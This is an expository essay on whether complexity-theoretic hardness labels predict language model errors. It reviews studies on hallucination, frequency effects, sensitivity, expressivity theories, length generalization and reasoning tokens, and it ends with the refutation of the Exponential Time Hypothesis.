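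"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists computational hardness as a source of error, alongside queries unlike the training data and falsehoods in the training text. Its example is a prompt that asks a model to decrypt a message without the secret key. If the encryption is secure, no practical classifier can tell the right message from a random one much better than by tossing a coin. If a calibrated model gets this distinction wrong at least 49.5% of the time and there are a million possible messages, the paper's bound puts its error rate at about 99% or more. Training on more examples of coded and decoded messages would not help. This hardness is stronger than what most complexity labels express, because secure encryption makes typical messages hard to decode and not just the worst ones, but few users ask a chatbot to break it.

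### The same steps with a less likely answer

If training explains errors, accuracy should vary with how common a task or an answer is, even when the computation stays the same. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text will lean towards likely text whenever it is unsure of the answer. GPT-4's scores fit the prediction:

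| Task | More common version | Accuracy | Less common version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with letters shifted by 13 | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | Answer is a jumble of words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is a jumble of words | 53% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
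| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$ (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$ | 0% |

The two versions in each row take essentially the same steps, so they get the same complexity label. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. Sorting numbers therefore served as a control in the sorting test, and GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

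The mistakes often replaced the correct text with more likely text. When McCoy and colleagues encoded a sentence about people building "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own".

McCoy and colleagues' counting experiment directly challenges forecasts based on input size. The models counted lists of 1 to 100 words or characters. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 (words) and 0.88 (characters) with how often the correct number appears in web text. The correlations with the size of the number were weaker, at 0.70 and 0.76. Since larger numbers tend to be rarer, they ran a second test that compared common numbers with rarer ones just above and below them. Accuracy was much higher on the common numbers, although the average list length was the same.

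Some of this advantage may be luck. If a model that loses count tends to answer with a round number, it will be right whenever the true count is round. List length had a separate, statistically significant effect when the models counted characters, but not when they counted words. The hotel chain would do best to consider both the number of reviews and whether the answer is unusual, but it can't know whether the answer is unusual until someone has counted.

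In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy at decoding shifted letters still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The rarity of the task mattered much less than it had for earlier models. o1-preview correctly formed acronyms from second letters 99.9% of the time, but when all the words began with the same letter, it again did worse at sorting them in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

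It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. This counts against the second position, because a token requirement based only on the number of steps would be the same for likely and unlikely answers. An operator who set a token budget by testing ordinary sentences could find it too small for part numbers or unusual names. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the percentages are not a guide to current error rates.

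### Solutions that training misses

Even with abundant data, training may not find a solution that the network can represent. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights to follow a trail through a list of words and output the neighbours of the words it visited. The last two letters of each word on the trail matched the first two of the next. They also trained the model on simpler tasks that together contained every operation the full task required. It learned all of the simpler tasks, but it needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as for all the simpler tasks combined. Training on the simpler tasks barely helped. The model eventually learned the full task, so it could evidently represent the solution, and a shortage of examples explains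 its earlier errors better than a shortage of layers does.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why training has particular trouble with some tasks. Take a yes-or-no question $f$ about $n$ bits, and let $s(x,f)$ be the number of bits in the input $x$ that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs:

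$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x s(x,f).$$

Parity has an average sensitivity of $n$, because flipping any bit always changes the answer. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, because flipping a bit changes the answer only when the other bits are tied or nearly tied. With 501 bits, the average sensitivity is 501 for parity, about 18 for majority, and 1 for a question about the first bit alone.

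High sensitivity is a problem because attention averages over the input, so a single bit among 500 has only a small effect on the result. A transformer that computes parity must amplify that effect until it reverses the answer. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard spread and so magnifies small differences when the original spread is tiny. Longer inputs need more amplification, and a slight change in the weights then upsets the result.

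Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by moving the weights a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction and averaging the squared change in the output, with "yes" and "no" represented by 1 and −1. Call this $L_{\rho,n}$. They prove that, for networks whose vectors are long enough relative to their depth,

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\,\liminf_{n \to \infty} L_{\rho,n} \;\geq\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{as_n(f)}{n} - \varepsilon,$$

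where $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially as the vectors get longer. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1. However small the change to the weights, on long enough inputs it causes an average squared error about as large as always answering 0, halfway between yes and no. For majority, $as_n(f)/n$ falls towards zero, so the theorem predicts no such fragility.

If a network's error is plotted as height over all possible settings of its weights, solutions to parity lie at the bottom of very narrow pits, while gradient descent tends to settle in wide valleys. In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the pits for parity became steeper as the input grew, while those for majority stayed far shallower. When Hahn and Rofin trained networks on part of a random function of ten bits, they filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one. According to *Language Models, Graph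 Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and others later found that low sensitivity also goes with wider valleys for functions with outputs other than yes or no.

So parity is hard to learn in a single pass, even though it is easy by the measures of depth and information flow. Reasoning tokens remove the difficulty. If the model writes after each bit whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, every step depends only on the new bit and the previous result. With this format, the solutions stayed in wide valleys even for inputs of about 300 bits.

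The theorem describes the loss landscape for very long inputs, not the path that training takes across it. It covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, which excludes the models behind chatbots. It also makes the training and complexity explanations harder to separate, because sensitivity, like a complexity class, is a property of the task that a theorist can calculate without seeing any training data. Sensitivity differs from a complexity class in that it concerns learnability rather than expressivity.

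### Questions that people find easy

The strongest recent evidence that hardness labels miss many errors comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average chance of getting all four variants right on four attempts each was 86%.

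Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). Bounds on depth and counting don't predict these errors, because the questions involve few objects and few steps. Extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for consistently right answers rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. The second position therefore fits the results on symbolic tasks but not those on perception.

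The 73% figure overstates how concentrated errors are in images, because 58% of the questions include an image. Those questions' share of the errors could be as little as 1.3 times their share of the question set. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so the mix of errors doesn't represent everyday use. A language model assigned the causes, though a second one chose the same cause 84% of the time.

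A less prominent result is stronger evidence against hardness labels. The four variants in a group require the same skill at about the same difficulty, so they would all get the same label. But when one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on a single variant and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. That variant had 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Another model's mistake on the exact question would have predicted an error better than the type of task.

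Familiarity also still matters. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either answered a well-known version of the question and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors resemble the bias towards likely text that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4, but they are a small share of the total. The visual errors aren't clear evidence for the training account either. They might come from poor training images or from the part of the network that turns an image into vectors, and Kelly and colleagues don't separate the two.

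Two other visual tests give mixed evidence. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failure to infer something not directly visible, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. But *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), on which the best model scored 10.6% and people averaged 96.1%, includes tasks such as counting the connected pieces of a drawing. That task is closely related to graph reachability, so complexity theorists could reasonably argue that complexity explains some of those failures. They could also object that *Humanity's First Exam* uses small problems, while hardness labels predict failure on large ones.

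### What better data cannot fix

The main reply from the complexity side is that no amount of data can remove a true limit on expressivity. Kalai and colleagues' own framework supports it. Let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest error rate on the valid-or-invalid test that any setting of the model's weights could achieve. Then $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ can't be lower, and

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{opt} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

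with the ratio taken prompt by prompt in the full version. They illustrate such a limit with a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Asked to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence about "He", it sees only "out of" both times. It can't know whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so over the two sentences it is wrong at least half the time, whatever text it trained on.

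Kalai and colleagues also attribute letter-counting errors to poor models. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and gave the correct answer, one. They assume that the two had similar training data, which would make the model the problem. But R1 also had extra training in how to reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

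The reply is sound, but it applies only where the limit takes effect at input sizes that people use. For most tasks, nobody knows the value of $\text{opt}$ for a real transformer at a realistic input size. For some tasks, such as following 50 swaps with 80 layers, $\text{opt}$ should be zero, so any errors must come from training.

Complexity is more practical for forecasting errors. To predict errors from training data, an operator would need to know how often a fact appeared in the training text, which developers of commercial models rarely disclose, or how likely the correct answer is as text, which requires having the answer. Labeling a query as computationally hard requires only the query and a theory. Training may well explain more of the errors and still be harder to use for predicting them.

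## Do the hardness labels match measured failures?

Anyone can label a task as hard or easy without seeing a model's training data, but the label can depend on which theory they choose. Majority, for example, is hard when judged by information flow but easy when judged by depth. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues used seven theories of what a transformer can do in a single pass to label the same list of tasks, then compared the labels with what trained models could do.

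### Seven theories of a single pass

The theories differ mainly in how they represent attention. Under hard attention, each head attends to exactly one position, so it can't average over a list. Hard-attention transformers that attend only to earlier positions recognize exactly the star-free languages, and the Star-free theory's labels come from this result. Membership in a star-free language can depend on the order of events in a text, such as a refund request after a complaint, but not on whether a count is odd or even. The AC0 labels come from results on hard-attention transformers that can also attend to later positions, and the TC0 labels come from results on transformers with ordinary attention, which does average.

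C-RASP is a small programming language, and theorists have shown how to turn any program written in it into a working transformer. A program can move information between positions only by counting. If it has computed some yes-or-no property $B$ at every position, it can compute

$$C(i) = \#[\,j \leq i : B(j)\,],$$

the number of positions up to $i$ at which $B$ holds. To check that brackets match, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the text if the closing brackets are never ahead and the totals are equal at the end. A task is easy if one program solves it at every size. Majority is easy by this standard and parity is not. Neither is finding review 212 in a list of any length, because C-RASP has no operation that fetches an item.

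Massively parallel computation (MPC) was designed to model large computing clusters. It splits the input across many machines, each with far less memory than the whole input needs, and the machines exchange messages in rounds. Rounds correspond to attention layers, so a task counts as easy if some fixed number of rounds is enough for inputs of every size. MPC is the most permissive of the seven because the machines can do unlimited work between rounds.

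The remaining two are the BAPO model and Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory, which is the only one that concerns what training finds. The sensitivity theory covers only functions of bits, so it has a label for 9 of the 19 tasks in the comparison. Star-free labels 8 of the 19 tasks easy, while TC0 and MPC label 17 easy. Many combinations of theory and task had no existing label, so Altabaa and colleagues had to prove new theorems to provide the missing ones.

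### Nineteen tasks and three tests

The tasks include majority, parity, index and graph reachability. Others include adding two binary numbers, combining the bits at two or three given positions, and checking whether a given link appears in a list of links. In the "sparse" tasks, the answer depends on a few fixed positions that the model has to discover during training. Four bracket tasks use one or two types of bracket, with or without a limit on how deeply they nest.

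In the k-hop induction task, the model starts from the last symbol of a sequence, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that symbol, and moves to the symbol after it. In the sequence d b a d c a, the first hop leads from the final "a" to "d", and the second from that "d" to "b".

Altabaa and colleagues ran three tests:

- Small transformers with four layers trained on one task at one size, between 8 and 256, and then answered new questions of the same size. They saw up to 65,536 training examples.
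- Other small transformers trained on sizes 8 to 32 and then faced sizes up to 256. This is a test of length generalization, meaning success on inputs longer than any in training.
- Five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered 128 questions at each of eight sizes from 8 to 128, with reasoning switched off.

To make tasks comparable, they rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. If $a$ is the accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of always giving the likeliest answer, the normalized accuracy is

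$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

The pass mark was 90%, which for a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers means 95% correct, or at most six mistakes in 128. A task counted as easy for pretrained models if at least one of the five passed at size 128. Grading was also generous for small models, which needed only one successful training run.

### Agreement and the base rate

The table gives the number of tasks on which each theory's labels matched the outcome. The last row shows the score of a rule that labels every task hard. The paper doesn't report this score, but it can be calculated from the published outcomes.

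| Source of labels | Small models, same size (19 tasks) | Small models, longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Hard" every time | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The pretrained models failed 15 of their 17 tasks. The two they passed were checking whether every bit was a one and checking whether a given link was in a list. Predicting failure on every task would therefore have matched the results better than any of the seven theories did.

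C-RASP's labels match the outcomes on 12 of the 17 tasks, which is about what chance would produce. It labels 12 tasks hard and 5 easy, and randomly shuffling those labels would match at least 12 outcomes 51% of the time. The tasks it labels hard make up 12/17 of the list and contain 11/15 of the failures. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives 1.04, barely above the 1 expected from random labels.

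The BAPO does a little better by this measure. Pretrained models failed all six of the tasks it labels hard, for a concentration of 1.13, but they also failed 9 of the 11 it labels easy. When models fail 15 of 17 tasks, the highest concentration any group can have is 17/15, or 1.13, so this test could hardly have shown the value of even a useful label. Setting the pass mark at a smaller size, where some of the models could still do majority and index, might separate the theories better.

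For small models trained on a single task, the labels help predict the outcomes. C-RASP matches 16 of 19, compared with 11 for the constant rule, and shuffled labels would do that well only about 0.6% of the time. That figure treats the 19 tasks as independent, although several are variants of one another. AC0 and the BAPO each match one more outcome than the constant rule, and TC0 and MPC each match one fewer.

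### Correct labels with wrong explanations

Parity shows that a hardness label can correctly predict failure for the wrong reason. It is hard by the star-free, AC0 and C-RASP criteria because no transformer of the kind they describe can compute it at every size. But the small transformers failed at size 8, where there are only 256 possible inputs. They got only 50% to 59% of their 65,536 training examples right, even though each input appeared about 256 times on average. Such a network can easily represent a table of 256 answers, so training must have failed to find it. Altabaa and colleagues think sensitivity comes closest to the true cause.

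Half of C-RASP's 12 matches on pretrained models have a similar problem. These are the three index tasks and the three induction tasks, which C-RASP labels hard because it has no operation for fetching an item by its content or position. But small transformers learned index at every size, and they learned one-hop induction and extended it to longer inputs in 5 of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding (how a model represents each token's position). Transformers can evidently do both, so the missing operation doesn't explain why pretrained models fail at them.

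Altabaa and colleagues also proved how much that omission matters. Suppose a prompt lists $2^m$ items, each with its own $m$-bit name, and then gives the name of the one to find. A single ordinary attention head can find it with vectors of about $m$ numbers, while a C-RASP program needs a number of counting steps that grows at least as fast as $2^m/m$. For about a million items, $m$ is 20 and $2^m/m$ is about 52,000.

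Anyone who wants to reuse a forecast needs to know why the models failed, because better training can fix a failure that the architecture doesn't cause. When the task was to check for a link, small models failed if they were trained only on whether the final answer was right. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and marked whether each link was the one in question. The models now passed at every size but one, where the best run reached 87%. The architecture was the same, but we can't tell how much each of the two changes contributed.

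### What an easy label leaves open

Across all seven theories, the label "hard" was correct for pretrained models in 38 of 40 cases, and "easy" in only 11 of 69. The result for "hard" is less impressive than it sounds, because the models failed so many tasks anyway. The "easy" label was wrong so often that it gives an operator no reason to trust an answer.

An easy label under TC0 or MPC means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out. C-RASP labels are based on a program that solves the task, but training may still not find that solution. For brackets of one type with no limit on nesting, only one of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding generalized to size 256, and in only one of its five training runs. That combination used no position encoding. One-hop induction needed relative encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, so no single choice of position encoding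 worked for every task.

The developer of a commercial model chooses its single position encoding before anyone asks the question an operator wants to label. None of the theories in the comparison can predict which encoding will help with which task.

### Large models fail at tasks that small ones learn

Small transformers' failures matched those of large pretrained models on only 11 of the 17 tasks, fewer than C-RASP's labels did. The pretrained models failed at majority, index, one-hop induction and both tasks with limited nesting, all of which small models learned at every size. But the pretrained models could check whether a link was in a list, which small models couldn't do with ordinary training.

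For majority, this is a serious problem for any explanation based on architecture alone. A four-layer transformer trained only on this task can compute the majority of 256 bits. If a far larger transformer can't do it for 128, the limit presumably comes from how the larger model learned, how it splits text into tokens, or having to learn thousands of other tasks with the same weights. This result is compatible with Schnabel and colleagues' conjecture that trained language models have a small effective bandwidth, but not with the idea that all transformers share that limit.

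The majority test also used random bits rather than the near-ties in Schnabel and colleagues' experiments, but it is still demanding. With 128 random bits, the numbers of ones and zeros differ by four or less in about a third of the lists. A model that guessed on those lists and got all the others right would be wrong on about 17% of all lists and fall well short of the pass mark. The failure therefore shows that the models misjudge more than a few random lists, but not that they would misjudge a lopsided one.

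The failure on Index is more surprising, because the task is easy under five of the seven theories and seems trivial to a person. In the small models' version, each position number was a single token whose meaning the model could learn from thousands of examples. A pretrained model has to match a written number such as 87 to a position in its tokenized text. It may fail at this step, although the experiment doesn't test this. If so, numbering the reviews would help with lookups as well as with counting.

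The bracket results deserve less weight. Models had to list, for every prefix of the text, all the symbols that could legally come next. At size 128, there are 257 such lists, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Without the four bracket tasks, the C-RASP labels match 11 of the 13 remaining outcomes, the same number as if every task were labeled hard.

### The same questions with reasoning on

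The seven theories cover only a single pass, so Altabaa and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with medium reasoning on the same prompts. It solved most of the task settings through size 128, including parity, majority and both kinds of reachability. Reachability is hard under all six theories that have a label for it (the sensitivity theory has none), so reasoning removed the failures that the theories predicted most consistently.

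The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three given positions are all ones. For brackets, the paper attributes the results to the answer format. For addition, 3% to 25% of answers ran out of tokens and counted as wrong, depending on how the prompt laid out the numbers. Leaving out these answers would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at medium sizes but wouldn't have changed any grade at size 128.

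The three-position exception is surprising because GPT-5 passed when it had to say whether the number of ones at three positions was odd, which requires the same lookups. The failure may have been narrow, since seven mistakes in 128 are enough to fail. Either way, a theory of depth or information flow wouldn't have predicted that this task would be one of the few that remained difficult.

This result comes from one model on artificial tasks of moderate size, and it doesn't show that reasoning would still work at size 10,000. But it suggests that single-pass labels will give many false alarms for a model that reasons before it answers.

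Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, looked for a simple relation between running time and the length of a model's reasoning. They gave five open-weight models 12 algorithmic tasks on lists of 10 to 100 items and compared the average number of tokens with the worst-case running time of the best known algorithms. The rank correlations ranged from 0.008 to 0.213. With only 12 tasks, a true correlation of 0.6 could still produce a measured value of 0.213, so these results are weaker evidence against a relation than they seem.

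In Wu and colleagues' tests on lists of 80 numbers, one model needed more tokens to sort half the lists correctly than to reach 50% accuracy on subset sum, an NP-hard problem about finding numbers that add up to a target. Sorting takes few steps per item, but the model has to write out every item and can make a mistake on any of them. Subset sum is hard in the worst case, but Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can often find a solution by trying a few plausible candidates. For a similar task, finding four numbers with a sum close to a target, accuracy with 10,000 tokens didn't fall steadily as the lists got longer.

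The same tasks tended to be difficult for different models. Wu and colleagues scored each task by a model's accuracy at a range of token budgets up to 16,000. The rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.83. The average was 0.94 on nine groups of problems about baggage fees, basketball contracts and taxes. An operator may learn more about whether a type of task is risky by testing another model on it than by looking up its running time.

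### C-RASP under favourable conditions

The strongest support for any hardness label comes from a narrower set of tasks, the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give a procedure that decides whether any regular language has a C-RASP program, so nobody has to judge which label applies. The procedure runs in polynomial time in the size of an algebraic description of the task.

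They then trained small transformers on 125 of these tasks with texts of up to 50 symbols and tested them on texts of up to 500. On tasks with a C-RASP program, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length. On the others, it collapsed soon after 50 symbols. The labels also separated tasks that look almost identical. Models can learn to generalize to longer texts made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not to longer texts made of "ab" and "aabb", a difference no earlier theory accounted for.

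Kraus and colleagues also call C-RASP "highly predictive" of length generalization, which fits its 13 matches out of 16, the best score in the seven-theory comparison. However, the conditions in Yang and colleagues' experiment favoured the theory. The transformers had no position encoding, as the theory assumes. For each task, the researchers chose the settings that worked best on long texts. They counted only training runs that reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths, and tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five such runs. So the labels predicted whether a model that had mastered short inputs would also handle long ones, not whether it would learn the task at all.

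Theorists are beginning to add quantities that the hardness labels lack. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) argues that program size matters, as well as whether a program exists. Models generalize to longer inputs on tasks with compact programs, but tasks that need large programs require so much training data that models fail in practice. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) derives bounds on how many examples a transformer needs to learn what a given C-RASP program computes, but doesn't test experimentally whether trained models match them. A label that included program size would be much more useful to an operator than "easy" or "hard".

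### Tasks that transformers captured and missed

Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, ask whether a model has learned a method or only patterns that hold at familiar sizes. A model first trains on problems up to some size $T_0$. To count as having captured the task, it must stay accurate at every larger size $T$ after seeing at most

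$$C_0 \log(T/T_0)$$

further examples, where $C_0$ is a constant that depends on the accuracy required. With this allowance, going from size 50 to 500 may take as many new examples as going from 500 to 5,000. The small allowance lets the model adjust to longer inputs without learning the task again.

They also proved that very wide transformers can't capture a task whose typical instances need much more than $T^2$ steps. This limit depends on an assumption about how closely a finite network approximates an infinitely wide one. Without that assumption, the limit is about $T^3$ steps.

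| Task | Allowed by the $T^2$ limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (find an earlier token and copy the next one) | Yes | Captured |
| Sorting | Yes | Captured |
| Finding a three-letter string | Yes | Captured on average, though not in every run |
| Shortest path between two points | Yes | Missed |
| Minimum cut (the fewest links whose removal separates two points) | Yes, just | Missed |
| Recognizing strings of a context-free grammar | No | Missed |

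On the induction task, a two-layer model that started at length 50 kept working up to 10,000. But the limit predicted only one of the three failures. Finding a shortest path takes roughly $T \log T$ steps on the networks in the experiment, far below $T^2$, yet the models needed more and more examples as the networks grew. A 40-layer model still failed at the minimum cut task. Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge that their bound needs refinement and point out that it doesn't guarantee success below the limit.

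Even the grammar failure is not decisive. No known general method recognizes such strings in $T^2$ steps, but nobody has proved that none exists. The experiment trained models to a fairly loose standard on this task, allowing error rates of 10% to 40%, and they still failed to meet it as the strings grew.

### The study that nobody has done

Researchers chose the tasks in all of these tests, usually because a theory yields definite results for them. Studies of realistic tasks don't test complexity classes. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) compared failures on programming benchmarks with measures of code structure, such as length and the number of branches. On one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, single measures accounted for up to 32% of the variation in failure rates. The paper found no significant relation on three other benchmarks.

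None of these studies took a random sample of queries from a deployed model and compared its errors with hardness labels fixed in advance. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model answers 10,000 queries in a month and makes 200 confident errors. In such a study, two people working separately would use written rules to label each query under each theory, and record its input size, before anyone sees an answer. If a theory labels 500 queries hard but the label doesn't predict errors, that group should contain about 10 confident errors, give or take 3. If hard queries are twice as likely as average to produce confident errors, it should contain about 20, so a sample of this size could reveal even a modest effect.

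To reduce the work of checking 10,000 answers, the researchers could check all 500 in the hard group and a random 2,000 of the rest, then scale up the number of failures in that sample to estimate the total for the rest. They would have to run the same queries with reasoning on and off, because a label might predict failures in one setting but not in the other.

The study should also compare the hardness labels with a stronger baseline than random labels. Long prompts probably produce more errors whatever the task, and queries that involve counting or searching tend to be long. The study should therefore compare hard and easy queries of similar length, and test whether the labels improve on a forecast based on prompt length and another model's error rate on the same type of task. If they don't, an operator has no reason to use the theory, even if its theorems are correct.

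## Can a real query be labelled before it is answered?

A study like that can start only once someone has decided which task each message contains. Hardness theorems don't settle this, because they describe task families, and a message is a single input, which has no complexity class. For the hotel chain's 500 reviews, one program could print "yes" without reading anything, and another could print "no". One of these programs gives the right answer in a single step. A lookup table can likewise store the right answers for any finite set of queries.

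To forecast an error on one query, an operator therefore needs the type of problem, the size of the input, and a measurement of where the model starts to fail on that type. Wu and colleagues show how to get this measurement in their work scoring the difficulty of algorithmic tasks. They had a model write one long solution, then they cut the text off at various points and asked for an answer from each fragment to find the model's accuracy at different token budgets. As the input lists grew, difficulty scores rose for the harder tasks but stayed about the same for the easier ones. Rewording the instructions changed the ranking of the tasks very little, with an average rank correlation of 0.91.

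*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single question $x$ with the right answer $y$. If $A(t_{\leq i})$ is the answer a model gives after the first $i$ steps of its reasoning, and $b_i$ is the cost of those steps, the difficulty of the question is

$$\hat\kappa(x,y) = \min\{\,b_i : A(t_{\leq i}) = y\,\}.$$

This number depends on the model as well as the question. Computing it also requires the right answer, so it can't serve as a forecast.

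### A question about a lease

Suppose a company uploads a lease with 120 clauses and 300 cross-references and asks, "If our insurance lapses, can the landlord end the lease?" Four passages matter:

- Clause 9 requires the tenant to keep the building insured.
- Schedule 2 lists clause 9 as a Core Obligation.
- Clause 22 says that a breach of a Core Obligation becomes a Default after 30 days.
- Clause 31 lets the landlord end the lease after a Default.

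One labeller might see a lookup that only requires finding and reading the termination clause. This is the index task, which is easy by both depth and information flow. Another might notice that the answer depends on whether a chain of references leads from clause 9 to clause 31, which makes it a reachability problem, hard by both measures. If clause 31 also requires written notice, a third labeller could object that following a path isn't enough, because the landlord's right depends on two conditions at once. The lease is then a set of if-then rules, like the Horn-SAT problem in the earlier table.

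Labellers who agree that a query is a reachability problem can still disagree about its size. The lease has 120 clauses, but the relevant chain has only three links. If size is the number of clauses, GPT-5.2 without reasoning would probably fail in a single pass, because its accuracy on reachability had dropped to chance by size 101. If size is the length of the chain, the model needs only three lookups. The better measure depends on how the clauses refer to each other. The model could follow the chain directly if each clause pointed to just one other, but this lease has 300 cross-references, so the model has to search.

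The size of the search also depends on the answer. If the landlord can end the lease, the model may find the chain after a few steps. If not, it has to follow every reference that leads out of clause 9 to rule this out. The labeller can't know which case applies without answering the question.

Even if a query's type and size are labelled correctly, the failure threshold might be wrong. The links were explicit in the reachability tests, whereas in a lease the model has to find them in legal prose. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) compared textbook and everyday versions of NP-hard optimization problems and found that presentation greatly affected performance, even for reasoning models. An operator would need to measure thresholds on leases, or at least on similar documents.

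### Letting a model do the labelling

Labelling millions of messages by hand is impractical, so a language model would probably have to do it. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), which studied models that write programs to solve combinatorial problems, found that the models settled on a problem type before they had finished reading the constraints. Given a shopping-route problem in which the traveller may skip some cities, GPT-5.3-Codex used a standard template that requires visiting every city, so its program ruled out the best route whenever that route skipped one. This habit would be harmful in a labeller, which might see the word "end" in the question about the lease and settle on "find the termination clause" without considering the rest.

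A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no system that extracts both problem type and input size from ordinary text. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) came closest, by predicting a question's difficulty category from its wording. A small DeepSeek model trained for this task chose the right category 66.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for o4-mini-high with a few examples in its prompt. Predicting a coarse category worked better than predicting difficulty as an exact number.

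A query's size may be easier to extract than its type. Ordinary software can count reviews or spreadsheet rows if they arrive as separate items. Asking a language model to count them in one pass would risk the kind of error that the label is meant to predict.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis supported

How fast a problem's running time grows with its size doesn't determine the running time at the size a user has. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is an extreme example. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition offers three options, and held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest problems with $n$ variables. A stronger form held that, as conditions get longer, no algorithm can do much better than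 trying all $2^n$ assignments.

OpenAI's algorithm disproved both. According to Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it needs at most

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps for $n$ variables and $m$ conditions. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards, and others simplified the argument. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page self-contained version by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

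Many other lower bounds rested on the hypothesis. It implied that no algorithm for finding $k$ people who all know each other in a group of $n$ could do much better than checking every group of $k$, which takes about $n^k$ steps. Its strong form implied that finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list takes about $n^2$ steps, roughly the same as comparing every pair. These bounds could still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. The new algorithm doesn't help with subset sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

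The hypothesis would also strengthen the earlier running-time bound on reasoning tokens. A model would need exponentially many tokens for the worst cases of 3-SAT, not just more than any polynomial number. But neither bound gives a token count for a formula with 50 variables.

None of this made any real query easier. If we ignore the hidden constant and use logarithms to base 2, the new exponent is about $0.97n$ for a million variables. For 1,000 variables it is about $1.05n$, which is worse than trying every assignment. The actual algorithm needs far larger inputs before it becomes useful. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the best version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, while the observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. The later, simpler algorithms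 may have different thresholds, but a theorem can overturn a worst-case label without making any input that fits in a computer easier to solve.

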